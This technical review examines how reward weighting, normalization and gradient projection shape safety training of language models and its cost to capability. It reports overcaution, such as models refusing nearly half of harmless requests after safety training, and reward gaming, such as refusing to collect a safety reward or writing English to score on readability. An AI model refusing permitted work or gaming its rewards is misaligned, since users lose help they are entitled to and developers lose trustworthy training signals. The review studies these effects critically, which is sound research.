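In ordinary gradient descent, an objective's influence depends on its weight multiplied by the length of its gradient, so doubling the scale of a loss has the same effect as doubling its weight. A safety reward with a weight of 0.1 may therefore have more or less than a tenth of the influence. A weight's effect is less predictable in GRPO, which divides rewards by the standard deviation of the total reward in each group of answers.

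Suppose four answers about storing cleaning products each earn a helpfulness reward of 1, and their safety rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. With a safety weight of 0.1, the totals are 1.1, 1.1, 1.0 and 1.0. The standard deviation is 0.05, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. A safety weight of 1 or 0.001 would give the same advantages.

Now suppose that helpfulness and safety are directly opposed, as they might be for the flatmate request:

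| Weights (helpfulness, safety) | Totals for two full answers and two refusals | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99, 0.01 | 0.99, 0.99, 0.01, 0.01 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 0.51, 0.49 | 0.51, 0.51, 0.49, 0.49 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 0.49, 0.51 | 0.49, 0.49, 0.51, 0.51 | −1, −1, +1, +1 |

On prompts where the rewards do not vary separately, raising the safety weight from 0.01 to 0.49 does not change the update, but raising it to 0.51 reverses it. On prompts where they do vary separately, the weight affects the update, but not in proportion to its size.

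*Self-Improvement with Auxiliary Rewards* (2026) describes the first kind of case outside safety. An answer earns the main reward by agreeing with the majority, and the auxiliary reward has a weight of 0.1, too small to overturn the main reward. But when all the answers to a question agree, the auxiliary reward alone determines the advantages, and normalization scales them up to full size. Without the auxiliary reward, such questions would not affect training.

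The scale of a reward matters as much as its weight. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, proved that, for uncorrelated rewards and large groups, the correlation between reward i and the advantage is

σᵢ / √(σ₁² + … + σ_K²)

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of reward i and K is the number of rewards. If two rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, although both have the same nominal weight.

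Ichihara and colleagues trained a Llama model to translate English into Japanese, using one reward for accuracy and another for readability. The readability reward varied more. Training with GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model wrote simple English instead of Japanese and scored 0.99 for readability. Their remedy, MO-GRPO, normalizes each reward separately before adding them. It reached 0.69 for readability and 0.66 for accuracy. They did not test a safety reward.

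Liu, Dong and colleagues at Nvidia (2026) showed in *GDPO* that GRPO also discards information about how many rewards an answer earned. For example, suppose two answers are scored on two rewards, each either 0 or 1. If the first answer earns neither reward, GRPO treats the second the same whether it earns one reward, for totals of (0, 1), or both, for totals of (0, 2).

| Totals | GRPO advantages | GDPO advantages |
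|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | −0.7071, +0.7071 | −0.7071, +0.7071 |
| (0, 2) | −0.7071, +0.7071 | −1.4142, +1.4142 |

The values are 0.7071 rather than 1 because Liu and colleagues use the sample standard deviation, which is larger in a small group. Like MO-GRPO, GDPO normalizes each reward separately. It then applies any weights and rescales the whole batch so that adding rewards doesn't make the advantages larger.

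Normalizing each reward separately, as GDPO does, doesn't resolve a direct conflict between them. In an example from Liu and colleagues, three answers score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other. GRPO's advantages are all zero because the totals are equal. With equal weights GDPO's are zero too, because normalization makes the two rewards exact opposites, although Liu and colleagues write that they would not be. With unequal weights, both methods favour the more heavily weighted reward, GDPO in proportion to the difference in weights and GRPO at full strength whatever the size of the difference.

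### When one reward is easier than the other

Even when rewards are normalized separately, training may favour whichever is easier to earn. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for using at most 4,000 tokens. Writing less is easier than solving harder problems. In a smaller model given the same two rewards, the length reward nearly reached its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness fell at first.

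Lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 hardly changed how often the 7-billion-parameter model's answers exceeded the limit. On the AIME competition problems, the rate changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 made a clear difference.

A more reliable remedy was to make the easy reward conditional on the hard one, so that a short answer earned the length reward only if it was also correct. The results on AIME were:

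| Training | Correct | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting checkpoint) | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, separate length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, separate length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, conditional length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, conditional length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With the conditional reward, changing the weight also had a steadier effect on length.

Bai and colleagues found that refusing is the easy way for a model to earn a safety reward. Counting safety only when the answer is also useful can remove this shortcut. *MOCC-R1* (2026), which trains a model to respond as a counsellor, multiplies the weighted sum of its other response-quality rewards by a safety score of 0 or 1. This is a stricter version of the multiplied reward that Yuan and colleagues used at OpenAI.

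### Testing the corrections on safety

Two papers from September 2026 tested such corrections with safety rewards. The variance of a total reward is the sum of the variances and covariances of its parts. In a three-reward example from *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026), the largest reward's variance alone makes up 91.1% of that sum. CorrGRPO instead divides by a sum of correlations, which doesn't depend on the scale of the rewards.

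They trained agents with equal rewards for finishing the user's task and for resisting malicious instructions hidden in the output of tools. Training took place in AgentDojo, a simulated environment, and they also tested the agents on Agent Security Bench, which was not part of training. For Qwen2.5-7B, the results were:

| Training | AgentDojo: tasks completed without an attack | Agent Security Bench: tasks completed without an attack | Agent Security Bench: joint score |
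|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.1% | 64.8% | 42.0% |
| GRPO | 90.5% | 30.0% | 31.4% |
| CorrGRPO | 85.7% | 59.8% | 47.9% |

The joint score counts a completed task only if the attack fails. GRPO more than doubled task completion in the training environment but halved it on the other benchmark. CorrGRPO avoided most of that drop.

It's less clear that better balance between the rewards explains the benefit. Within a group, CorrGRPO multiplies all of GRPO's advantages by the same number, so it doesn't change the relative weight of the two rewards. With yes-or-no rewards, that number is usually a half or less, so part of the benefit could come from smaller updates or a relatively stronger KL penalty. GRPO might match these effects with different settings.

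Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *ORPG*, worked on gradients instead of rewards. Their method computes a separate gradient for each reward. If the two agree in direction but one is much longer, it reduces the imbalance. For example, it may mix in a version of the step in which a length ratio of 9 to 1 becomes 3 to 1. If they conflict, it applies PCGrad. The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on helpfulness and harmlessness, with three runs per method. Higher is better on both scores:

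| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 5.107 | 6.411 |
| GDPO | 5.174 | 6.435 |
| Sum of separate gradients | 5.193 | 6.695 |
| PCGrad | 5.212 | 6.710 |
| CAGrad | 5.183 | 6.626 |
| ORPG | 5.589 | 6.904 |

GDPO was only slightly better than GRPO, and PCGrad had almost no effect. The gradients never conflicted in the runs with PCGrad or the plain sum, so PCGrad had no conflicts to remove, and the small difference between those two methods is noise. Nearly all of ORPG's improvement came from rebalancing gradients that did not conflict.

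Rebalancing gradients amounts to changing the effective weights. ORPG did better than the plain sum on both scores, so it didn't simply trade one for the other. But Fang and colleagues didn't show results for the plain sum across a range of weights, and a different weight might have narrowed the gap.

### A weight that changes during training

A safety weight is hard to choose in advance if its effect is unpredictable. In Safe RLHF, the developer instead chooses an acceptable level of harm, and the algorithm adjusts the weight during training to meet it.

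Dai and colleagues trained a reward model r on judgements of helpfulness and a cost model c on judgements of harmfulness. They also had people label each answer as safe or unsafe, and trained the cost model to give unsafe answers a positive cost and safe ones a negative cost. A limit needs such a fixed zero point, which an ordinary reward model lacks. To keep the average cost at or below a limit d, training repeats three steps:

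1. The language model answers a batch of prompts, and the cost model scores the answers.
2. The weight λ rises if the average cost is above the limit and falls if it is below. In its simplest form, the rule is λ ← max(0, λ + η_λ(average cost − d)), where η_λ sets how fast λ changes.
3. The language model takes a reinforcement learning step on the combined reward r(x, y) − λ · c(x, y).

The weight λ is a Lagrange multiplier that sets the penalty for harm. Suppose a full answer to the flatmate request has a helpfulness of 1 and a cost of 1, while a refusal has a helpfulness of 0.2 and a cost of −1. The combined rewards are 1 − λ and 0.2 + λ, so the refusal has the higher reward once λ is above 0.4. If λ starts at 0, training favours the full answer, the average cost exceeds the limit, and λ rises until the refusal has the higher reward. Once harmful answers are rare enough, λ falls and helpfulness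 counts for more again.

If λ settles at a positive value, the gradients satisfy ∇E[r] = λ∇E[c]. Training on a weighted sum with λ fixed at that value has the same stationary point. Safe RLHF therefore automates the search for a weight, and the compromise it reaches may be one that a fixed weight could also reach.

In 2023, Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of Safe RLHF to Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model. Harmful answers on their test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Elo ratings, which here summarize how often human judges preferred one model's answers to another's, rose by 364 points for helpfulness and 238 for harmlessness. Alpaca had received no preference training, so these gains don't show how the model would compare with one given the same preference training without the safety objective.

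The paper also compared Safe RLHF with seven fixed weights, from 0.01 to 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and weights of 5 or more improved one objective but worsened the other, while weights of 1 and 2 gave smaller improvements than Safe RLHF. Most claims that there is no trade-off are tested less thoroughly, although a fixed weight between 2 and 5 might have done as well as Safe RLHF.

Han (2026) found in *Safety as a Budget* that the multiplier λ can stop working inside GRPO. If p is the harm score of an answer to a harmful prompt, its reward is 1 − p and its penalty is λp, for a total of 1 − (1 + λ)p. GRPO then divides by the group's standard deviation, which cancels the factor 1 + λ. In Han's experiments on a 2-billion-parameter model that reads images and text, λ rose to between 3.2 and 4.7, yet the model answered 10.2% of adversarial prompts harmfully, compared with 8.9% without any limit.

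*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proposes normalizing each term first and applying the multipliers afterwards, so that changing one doesn't alter the relative influence of the others. With this change, Han's model still gave harmful answers to 7.6% of the prompts, because the automatic scorer was badly calibrated. It put the refusal rate on harmless requests at 18% when the true rate was about 2%. Training therefore behaved as if the model were breaking its 10% limit on refusals, and kept raising the penalty for refusing. Han corrected the scores with a few hundred labelled answers:

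| Training (average of three seeds) | Harmful answers | Refusals of harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without limits | 8.9% | 1.3% |
| Limits, original scores | 7.6% | 2.7% |
| Limits, corrected scores | 4.8% | 4.0% |

The last version was safer than plain GRPO with every seed. It also refused more of the harmless requests in the table, though there were only 100 of them. On another 400, Han reports a refusal rate of at most 2%. Scores on 300 general questions did not change, but a test that small could easily miss a loss of several points.

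Han also compared a changing weight with a fixed one. The rate of harmful answers was 9.7% with a fixed weight of 2 and 7.1% with a multiplier that ended at 2.09. This is only weak support for Dai and colleagues' case for adjusting the weight during training, because each figure comes from a single seed.

### What a fair comparison needs

Imagine that a developer reports a helpfulness score of 74 for a new safety method, compared with 68 for a weighted sum. A sweep of weights might look like this:

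| Method | Safety weight | Helpfulness | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0 (matched control) | 76 | 30% |
| Weighted sum | 0.1 | 76 | 18% |
| Weighted sum | 0.3 | 74 | 8% |
| Weighted sum | 0.6 | 68 | 4% |
| New method | – | 74 | 8% |

The new method is no better than a weighted sum with a weight of 0.3. The developer had compared it with a weighted sum that used a different weight. The sweep also shows that harmful answers can fall from 30% to 18% with no measured loss of helpfulness, but cutting them to 4% lowers helpfulness by eight points. A claim that a safety objective doesn't reduce helpfulness should therefore state the level of safety it applies to. The new method also needs a sweep, over whatever setting controls its trade-off, because two fronts can cross and each method can be better over part of the range.

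The control needs as much tuning as the safety-trained models. If a developer tries 54 combinations of weight and learning rate for the safety objective but reuses an old learning rate for the control, the comparison favours the safety-trained models. Even if all 54 combinations were equally good and their scores varied with a standard deviation of one point, the best would score about 2.3 points above the average by luck alone. To avoid this, the developer should choose the settings on one set of prompts, retrain the chosen models and the control with several new seeds, and test them on other prompts.

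All this takes a lot of compute. In steps of 0.1, there are nine ways to divide the weight between two objectives and 36 ways to divide it among three, and each needs its own search over learning rates. Royer and colleagues found that, in image models, the relative performance of different weights was often consistent across sizes of the same kind of network. If the same is true of language models, a developer could run the full sweep on a small model and train only the most promising weights, along with the control, at full size.

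## Confining safety updates to directions that spare capability

Varying the weight on the safety objective shows how much capability is lost at each level of safety. Several recent methods aim to make this sweep unnecessary by restricting safety updates to directions that the model's other abilities barely use, so that safety could in principle rise without an alignment tax. The best of them nearly achieve this on ordinary benchmarks. However, their guarantees cover only the examples or gradients that the developers chose to protect, and few of the experiments check whether the model now refuses harmless requests.

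### How null-space projection works

Each layer of a language model multiplies its inputs, called activations, by a weight matrix W. If ordinary questions never produce activations in some direction, then changing how W treats that direction can't alter the answers to those questions. Null-Space constrained Policy Optimization (NSPO), the method that Niu and colleagues compared with plain DPO, relies on this fact. It has five steps:

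1. Run the starting model on 1,000 general examples and record the activations that reach each weight matrix. These form a matrix K, with one column per token.
2. Multiply K by its transpose. The result, KKᵀ, is far smaller than K, and any direction that is unused in one is unused in the other.
3. Find the eigenvectors of KKᵀ. Each is a direction, and its eigenvalue measures how strongly the general examples use it. Collect the eigenvectors with eigenvalues up to 0.0005 in a matrix Û.
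4. Form the projection P = ÛÛᵀ, which keeps the part of a vector that lies in these little-used directions and removes the rest.
5. Train with GRPO on a safety reward, but replace the gradient G of each weight matrix with GP.

If the general examples don't use the kept directions at all, PK is zero and a training step leaves the layer's output on those examples unchanged:

(W − ηGP)K = WK − ηG(PK) = WK

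For example, a layer might have two activations and one output. The general examples produce activations of (1, 0) and (2, 0), so the second activation is always zero. Projection changes a safety gradient of (3, 4) to (0, 4). One step with a learning rate of 0.1 then leaves the output on the general examples unchanged. On a harmful request with activations of (1, 1), the output falls by 0.4, compared with 0.7 without projection.

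This gives stronger protection than PCGrad because it also accounts for curvature. The capability loss is flat along a truly unused direction, so the size of the step doesn't matter. If training projects its update to every matrix it changes, each layer passes the same activations to the next, so the model gives the same output on the 1,000 examples after any number of steps.

Real models have almost no such directions. The main activations of Llama3-8B have 4,096 entries, and 1,000 examples contain many more tokens than that, so K has at least a small component in nearly every direction. NSPO therefore needs the cutoff of 0.0005, which makes the protection approximate. The proof also assumes plain gradient descent, and if Adam rescales the entries after the projection, the step can leave the protected space.

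Niu and colleagues also prove that the projected gradient is still a direction of improvement for safety, because its inner product with the original gradient can't be negative. The theorem doesn't guarantee a minimum rate of progress. In the example, projection keeps 64% of the first-order gain in safety. If harmful requests used only the same directions as general ones, projection would keep none of that gain.

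### What NSPO preserved

Niu and colleagues trained two models on about 11,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, with Llama Guard 4 supplying the reward. The first two rows below give attack success, where lower is better:

| Test | Llama3-8B: start | Llama3-8B: NSPO | Qwen2.5-7B: start | Qwen2.5-7B: NSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 7.50% | 0.18% | 13.83% | 0.50% |
| SORRY-Bench | 34.15% | 16.81% | 41.88% | 19.54% |
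| MMLU | 63.79% | 63.64% | 71.71% | 71.74% |
| SuperGPQA | 23.18% | 22.47% | 27.72% | 27.68% |
| AlpacaEval | 96.15% | 93.23% | 94.35% | 94.33% |
| GSM8K | 75.44% | 76.42% | 81.65% | 81.96% |
| MATH | 27.55% | 27.10% | 74.80% | 75.05% |
| OlympiadBench | 5.70% | 5.00% | 37.80% | 39.00% |
| LiveCodeBench | 13.37% | 13.43% | 24.07% | 24.05% |

Of the 14 capability scores, six rose and eight fell, and seven of the eight drops were less than a point. The starting checkpoint is a reasonable baseline because NSPO is a separate, safety-only training stage, and a developer who skipped it would have had that checkpoint.

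The exception is AlpacaEval on Llama3-8B, which fell by 2.92 points. Niu and colleagues write that no drop exceeded 2.67, which doesn't match their table. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to those of Alpaca-7B, a much weaker model, so scores are close to the ceiling. The shortfall from a perfect score grew by three quarters, from 3.85 to 6.77 points. If the published errors are standard errors, the 95% interval for the drop runs from 0.6 to 5.3 points. With 14 comparisons, a change this clear would appear by chance about one time in five, so the drop suggests a loss of capability but doesn't firmly establish one.

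The data in K came from common-sense, mathematics and code datasets. Niu and colleagues cite the same papers for two of these datasets as for two of their benchmarks, AlpacaEval and GSM8K, so the protected examples were close to part of what the benchmarks measured. However, K did not specifically target the academic knowledge that MMLU and SuperGPQA test. A further experiment on Qwen suggests that the protection extends somewhat beyond the data in K. When K contained only code, GSM8K accuracy was 83.2%, slightly above the starting score, while AlpacaEval fell by two points to 92.4%.

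The projection seems to matter. GRPO with neither a projection nor a KL penalty made the models safe but clearly damaged their general abilities. Adding the KL penalty prevented most of that damage but made the models much less safe. NSPO, which uses the projection without the penalty, combined safety and general ability better than either version of GRPO. It also adds little computation, with a training step on Llama3-8B taking 85 seconds, compared with 81 for GRPO without the penalty.

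NSPO appears to strike a different compromise between safety and capability than the best competing method, Bi-Factorial Preference Optimization (BFPO), which trains on preference pairs labelled for both helpfulness and safety. On Llama3-8B, BFPO beat NSPO on six of the seven capability tests, including AlpacaEval by 97.2% to 93.2%, but its HarmBench attack success rate was 4.2%, compared with NSPO's 0.2%.

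### More protection leaves less room for safety

A developer who uses NSPO doesn't choose a safety weight, but does choose how many examples go into K and how strict the cutoff is. More examples use more directions, and a lower cutoff counts more directions as used. Either change leaves fewer directions for safety training. Averaging the scores that Niu and colleagues report for Qwen gives:

| Setting | Attack success (six tests) | Capability (seven tests) |
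|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 9.3% | 58.9% |
| 512 examples | 4.1% | 58.8% |
| 1,024 examples | 4.9% | 59.3% |
| 1,536 examples | 4.8% | 59.4% |
| 2,048 examples | 4.5% | 59.2% |
| Cutoff of 0.05 | 4.2% | 59.1% |
| Cutoff of 0.005 | 4.4% | 59.1% |
| Cutoff of 0.0005 | 4.7% | 59.3% |

The results only loosely fit the steady trade-off that Niu and colleagues describe as the number of examples grows. Attack success rises with the first increase in examples but then falls, and capability drops slightly at 2,048 examples. The cutoff has a more regular effect, but changing it a hundredfold moves capability by only 0.2 points. The trade-off is shallow over this range, but it would have to become steep eventually, because a K that used every direction would leave safety training nothing to change.

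It could also be large for particular requests. Suppose K includes the question about storing cleaning products, and the flatmate request produces almost the same activations. Projection then lets training act only on the small difference between their activations. Making the model refuse the flatmate request takes a large change in the weights along that difference, which could affect any other input whose activations have a component in that direction. If K leaves out the storage question, nothing protects it. The appendix includes a judge's instructions for OR-Bench, a test of over-refusal, but the paper reports no OR-Bench scores, so it gives no evidence on how NSPO handles such pairs.

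### Updates of rank one

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) limits how many directions an update can use, without choosing them in advance. It freezes W and trains two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + (α/r) BA

B has r columns and A has r rows, so the update has rank r at most, and α sets its scale. At rank 1, the update responds to a single direction in the layer's input and changes the output along a single direction. A rank-1 update to a 4,000 by 4,000 matrix requires training 8,000 numbers instead of 16 million.

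Xue and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, tried this on supervised refusal training, using the DirectRefusal data that caused the largest losses in the Safety Tax study. They trained three reasoning models from the DeepSeek-R1 family, with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Ordinary fine-tuning spread its changes across many directions. In most layers of the largest model, the update's stable rank, a measure of how many directions carry most of the change, was about 40 to 100. Most of this change looked unnecessary, because earlier research had found that one or a few directions control much of a model's refusal behaviour.

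Rank-1 updates made the models about as safe as full fine-tuning did, while scores in competition mathematics, science and programming stayed close to those of the starting models. The 7-billion-parameter model improved, and the largest lost a little in mathematics and programming. In the largest model, rank 1 balanced safety and capability at least as well as higher ranks did, and updating only 16 of its 48 layers, in the middle of the network, was often enough.

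At least part of the apparent loss of programming ability after full fine-tuning was over-refusal, which the usual test format hid. A common programming test starts the model's answer for it, with a sentence announcing a Python script. Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain in the appendix that they removed this opening because it pushed the fully fine-tuned model to write code when it would otherwise often have refused. They suspect that the opening also explains why Jiang and colleagues found so little damage to programming ability in *SafeChain*.

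The comparison may favour LoRA. Xue and Mirzasoleiman used a learning rate of 0.00005 for both LoRA and full fine-tuning, although full fine-tuning often needs a lower rate. They also evaluated a checkpoint after every pass through the data and compared those with the best trade-offs between safety and capability, which favours checkpoints that scored well by chance on a test as small as AIME. They excluded jailbreaks from their study and report no separate test of over-refusal.

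### When the theory predicts damage

To explain why low rank helps, Xue and Mirzasoleiman analyse linear regression. The base task is the ability to preserve, and its correct weights are a matrix Θ. Its intrinsic dimension is

d = (sum of the squared singular values of Θ) / (largest squared singular value of Θ)

which is roughly the number of directions over which the ability is spread. Let C be the loss of a model that always predicts zero and so has no ability at all, and let r_s be the rank needed to learn the safety task. If the LoRA rank r is at least r_s, then

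base-task loss ≤ C · (r − r_s) / d + a small remainder

The damage comes from surplus rank, meaning rank beyond what the update needs to fit the safety task. The update can use this surplus to lower the training loss slightly further by cancelling the strongest directions of the base task, because those directions respond to noise in the safety data. Two surplus ranks raise the base-task loss by at most 2% of C when an ability is spread evenly over 100 directions, but they can destroy an ability spread over only two. A second theorem shows that an update whose rank is far below the safety task's intrinsic dimension can't fit that task well.

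Full fine-tuning in this model erases the base task, but only if it runs until the loss stops falling. If the safety signal is ten times as strong as the noise, the base-task weights have shrunk by 4.5% by the time the error on the safety task is down to 1% of its initial size, a loss of 0.2% of C. Stopping early would then protect the ability almost as well as LoRA. This makes the lack of a search over learning rates more important, since gentler full fine-tuning might have closed much of the gap.

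LoRA did not work on Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a model trained to follow instructions but not to reason at length. Xue and Mirzasoleiman suggest that following instructions has a lower intrinsic dimension than reasoning, but they measured neither. The formula doesn't obviously support this explanation, because at rank 1 there is no surplus and the bound predicts almost no damage whatever the value of d. If the experiment used their default of rank 1, the theory can explain the failure only if it is extended beyond a single matrix. For example, some layers may have needed no safety update, so all their rank was surplus. The model's size may instead explain the failure, since it was much smaller than the other three.

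The theory also assumes that the safety task and the base task use orthogonal inputs, so it does not cover the hardest case, in which two similar requests need different answers.

Xue and Mirzasoleiman also tried to make the update orthogonal to the original weights by removing, after training, the part that overlapped with the 64 strongest directions of each weight matrix. This made the model less safe, so they scaled up the rest of the update by up to a quarter. The resulting model did better on AIME and GPQA, slightly better on one programming test and slightly worse on the other.

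### Protecting a few gradient directions

Orthogonal Gradient Projection for Safety Alignment (OGPSA) protects gradients instead of activations. Sun and colleagues introduced it in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*. They compute one gradient on 200 examples of helpful answers and another on 200 examples of truthful ones, then turn the two into perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of a matrix U. Each safety step uses

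g̃_s = g_s − U(Uᵀg_s)

Unlike PCGrad, OGPSA removes the shared part even when it would have helped capability. Sun and colleagues prove that the remaining direction is the steepest for safety among those that leave both reference losses unchanged to first order. They state that this guarantee is local and covers only the chosen losses, not other abilities.

The directions also go out of date as the model changes. Sun and colleagues recomputed them every 30 steps in supervised training and every 5 in DPO. Computing them only once eliminated most of the benefit for factual recall.

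Here are the results of supervised refusal training on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Higher is better throughout:

| Test | Start | Full fine-tuning | LoRA | OGPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject (safety under jailbreaks) | 44.8 | 90.5 | 95.5 | 87.4 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.3 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 3.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 64.3 | 57.3 | 51.4 | 63.0 |
| MMLU | 73.5 | 72.0 | 71.5 | 73.2 |
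| AdvGLUE (altered language tests) | 77.6 | 69.5 | 69.8 | 69.7 |

OGPSA recovered most of what full fine-tuning had lost on three of the capability tests, but lost about three points of safety. It recovered almost nothing on AdvGLUE, where the model still scored nearly eight points below its starting checkpoint. On Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, IFEval fell from 67.3% to 60.3% with OGPSA and to 57.1% without it.

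LoRA did badly here, which is consistent with the failure Xue and Mirzasoleiman found on an instruction-tuned model. But the two papers also set learning rates differently. Sun and colleagues used 0.0001 for LoRA, a hundred times their rate for full fine-tuning, whereas Xue and Mirzasoleiman used the same rate for both. In each paper, the learning rates would favour the method that did better.

The headline measure for OGPSA is "average gain", the mean percentage change from the starting score over ten tests. Adding OGPSA to supervised training followed by DPO raised the average gain on Qwen from 34.0% to 42.7%. SimpleQA accounts for 7.5 points of that increase, because going from 0.5% to 3.0% correct is a very large relative change. On Llama, SimpleQA contributes more than the entire improvement. Sun and colleagues advise reading the average together with the individual scores.

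The capabilities OGPSA preserves depend partly on the reference data. In supervised training, using only the helpful examples brought the SimpleQA score back to just 1.2%, while using only the truthful ones brought it to 3.7%. Yet 200 school mathematics problems, none of them factual questions, also restored it to 3.4%. Perhaps refusal training had made the model reluctant to answer, and any reference data that rewarded answering could counteract this. With the original helpful and truthful data, GSM8K accuracy was slightly higher under OGPSA than under full fine-tuning (90.8% against 89.6%), so OGPSA didn't harm mathematics even though it had not been set to protect it.

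The safety tests can't detect over-refusal. Sun and colleagues used only the unsafe half of XSTest, a benchmark that also contains harmless prompts written to look dangerous, and their other safety tests likewise give better scores for refusing. They report no error bars.

### A bound on the total loss

*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026), from a different group, combines a similar projection with reinforcement learning. It trains on safety and reasoning problems together. One set of rewards covers the safety of the reasoning and the answer, the consistency between them, and the usefulness of the answer. When the safety gradient g_s conflicts with the reasoning gradient g_r, SAVeR² removes the conflicting part of g_s, as PCGrad would, to get g̃_s, but leaves g_r unchanged. It then updates the model along g̃_s + βg_r, where β sets the weight on reasoning.

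The main theorem separates the first-order cost from the rest. To first order, no step harms reasoning, so only curvature can cause a loss. If L is the largest curvature along the path, the total rise in the reasoning loss after T steps is at most

(L/2) · Σ η_t² ‖g̃_s + βg_r‖²

where the sum runs over the T steps. A low learning rate keeps this small if the steps are plain gradient steps. At the rate of 0.000005 that the researchers used, a gradient of length 1 gives a step with a squared length of 2.5 × 10⁻¹¹. Adam instead moves each parameter by up to roughly the learning rate, so in a model with 7 billion parameters the squared length could reach about 0.18. The published bound wouldn't apply to such a run, and a corrected one might be too loose to be useful.

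The theorem compares the final model with the starting one. Because SAVeR² also trains on reasoning problems, gains from that training could hide a loss caused by the safety objective. A control trained on the same reasoning data without safety rewards would reveal any such loss.

The algorithm can also leave some reasoning problems unprotected. At each step it draws a set of problems, keeps those whose gradients conflict least with the safety gradient, and projects against the average of those gradients. This selection preserves more of the safety gradient, but it leaves out the problems that most need protection. Suppose the inner products of the safety gradient with the gradients of four problems are 1, 1, −3 and −3. The average is −1, so projecting against all four would remove a conflict. If the algorithm keeps only the first two, the average is 1 and it removes nothing, although the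 step still harms performance on the other two.

The average score on five capability tests changed little for three models from the DeepSeek-R1 family. It went from 45.9% to 47.4% at 1.5 billion parameters, from 65.5% to 64.8% at 7 billion and from 73.4% to 73.8% at 14 billion. The largest single loss was on LiveCodeBench, where the 7-billion-parameter model fell from 39.8% to 33.7%. That is 10 fewer programs out of 166, too few to tell a real loss from noise. The method also worked on the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and its MMLU score fell by 1.3 points.

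The projection may explain only part of the preserved capability. Without it, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 90.6% on MATH500 instead of 93.1% and solved two fewer LiveCodeBench problems. Training on a mixture of safety and reasoning problems may explain much of the rest.

### Changing the data instead of the gradient

Distribution-grounded refinement (DGR) rewrites the safety examples to resemble the target model's own outputs, without changing the training step. It does this because a refusal written by a person or another model differs from the target model's usual writing in many ways unrelated to safety, and supervised training makes the model imitate all of them.

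Suppose instead that a developer samples answers from the model itself and keeps only the safe ones. The average gradient of their log-probability is then

E[ ∇ log π(y|x), given that y is safe ] = ∇ log P(safe | x)

where P(safe | x) is the model's total probability of answering prompt x safely. The first step makes safe answers more likely overall, with no pressure towards a foreign style. If the model already answers safely every time, the gradient is zero. Rewritten examples only approximate this ideal, since a model that never refuses a request has no safe answers to sample.

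Two results described earlier suggest that safety data does less damage when it resembles what the model itself would write. In the Safety Tax study, the SafeChain data did less damage to a model from the same family as the one that wrote it, and the Index SLM model forgot less when it trained on its own refusals. Other things differed in both comparisons, so neither shows that the style of the data was the cause. Training on familiar data may also still reduce capability, because making a refusal more likely changes parameters that the model uses for other answers.

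### Over-refusal after projection

The clearest evidence of a cost that gradient projection does not prevent comes from the over-refusal tests of SAVeR². Sun and colleagues used three sets of harmless requests, many of them written to look dangerous, and compared versions of the 7-billion-parameter model trained with and without extra rewards for answering such requests:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Attacks resisted |
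|---|---|---|
| Starting checkpoint | 4.7% | 51.7% |
| SAVeR² without harmless requests in training | 47.7% | 99.0% |
| SAVeR² with harmless requests in training | 22.3% | 96.1% |

Without the extra rewards, the model refused nearly half of the harmless requests. The safety scores in the paper's main results match those of this version, but the paper bases its claim of low over-refusal on the version with the extra rewards. That version still refused almost five times as many harmless requests as the starting checkpoint, though it compared well with most rival safety methods, one of which refused 35%.

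This is to be expected, because the projection protects the gradients of mathematics, programming and knowledge problems, and a model can keep solving those while refusing to explain which cleaning products to store apart. A developer can add harmless questions like this one to the protected data or to the training itself. Sun and colleagues added them to training, which more than halved the needless refusals but also lowered the share of attacks the model resisted by about three percentage points.

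## Costs in rare outputs

The needless refusals that followed SAVeR² training were common enough to appear in a small test. If a safety objective spoils only one answer in a thousand, most benchmarks won't show it, but a model that handles ten million requests will give 10,000 spoiled answers.

Rare outputs like these form the tail of a model's output distribution. A safety objective can make severe harms in the tail rarer, as intended, but it can also make the model refuse ordinary requests or answer them bizarrely more often. If the objective limits only the average harm, the trained model can still give a few very harmful answers as long as the others are mild.

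### How an average hides a tail

Suppose that safety training improves 99.9% of answers by 0.01 points on some scale of quality and worsens the other 0.1% by 10 points. The average changes by

0.999 × 0.01 − 0.001 × 10 = −0.00001

which is nothing for practical purposes. A test of 1,000 prompts also has a 37% chance of missing every damaged answer, and it would then show a small improvement on all 1,000.

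Accuracy benchmarks make such damage even harder to detect, because they score each answer only as right or wrong. A small arithmetic error and a page of gibberish each count as one wrong answer. If 0.1% of a model's answers turned into gibberish, its accuracy would fall by at most 0.1 percentage points, but an unpaired comparison on GSM8K can reliably detect only drops of about 3.3 points or more.

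### What a clean test rules out

A developer can count failures directly instead of averaging scores. If each answer fails with probability p, then n independent prompts all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this probability 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

With no failures in 1,000 prompts, the bound is about 0.3%. The result is therefore compatible with 30,000 failures in ten million similar requests.

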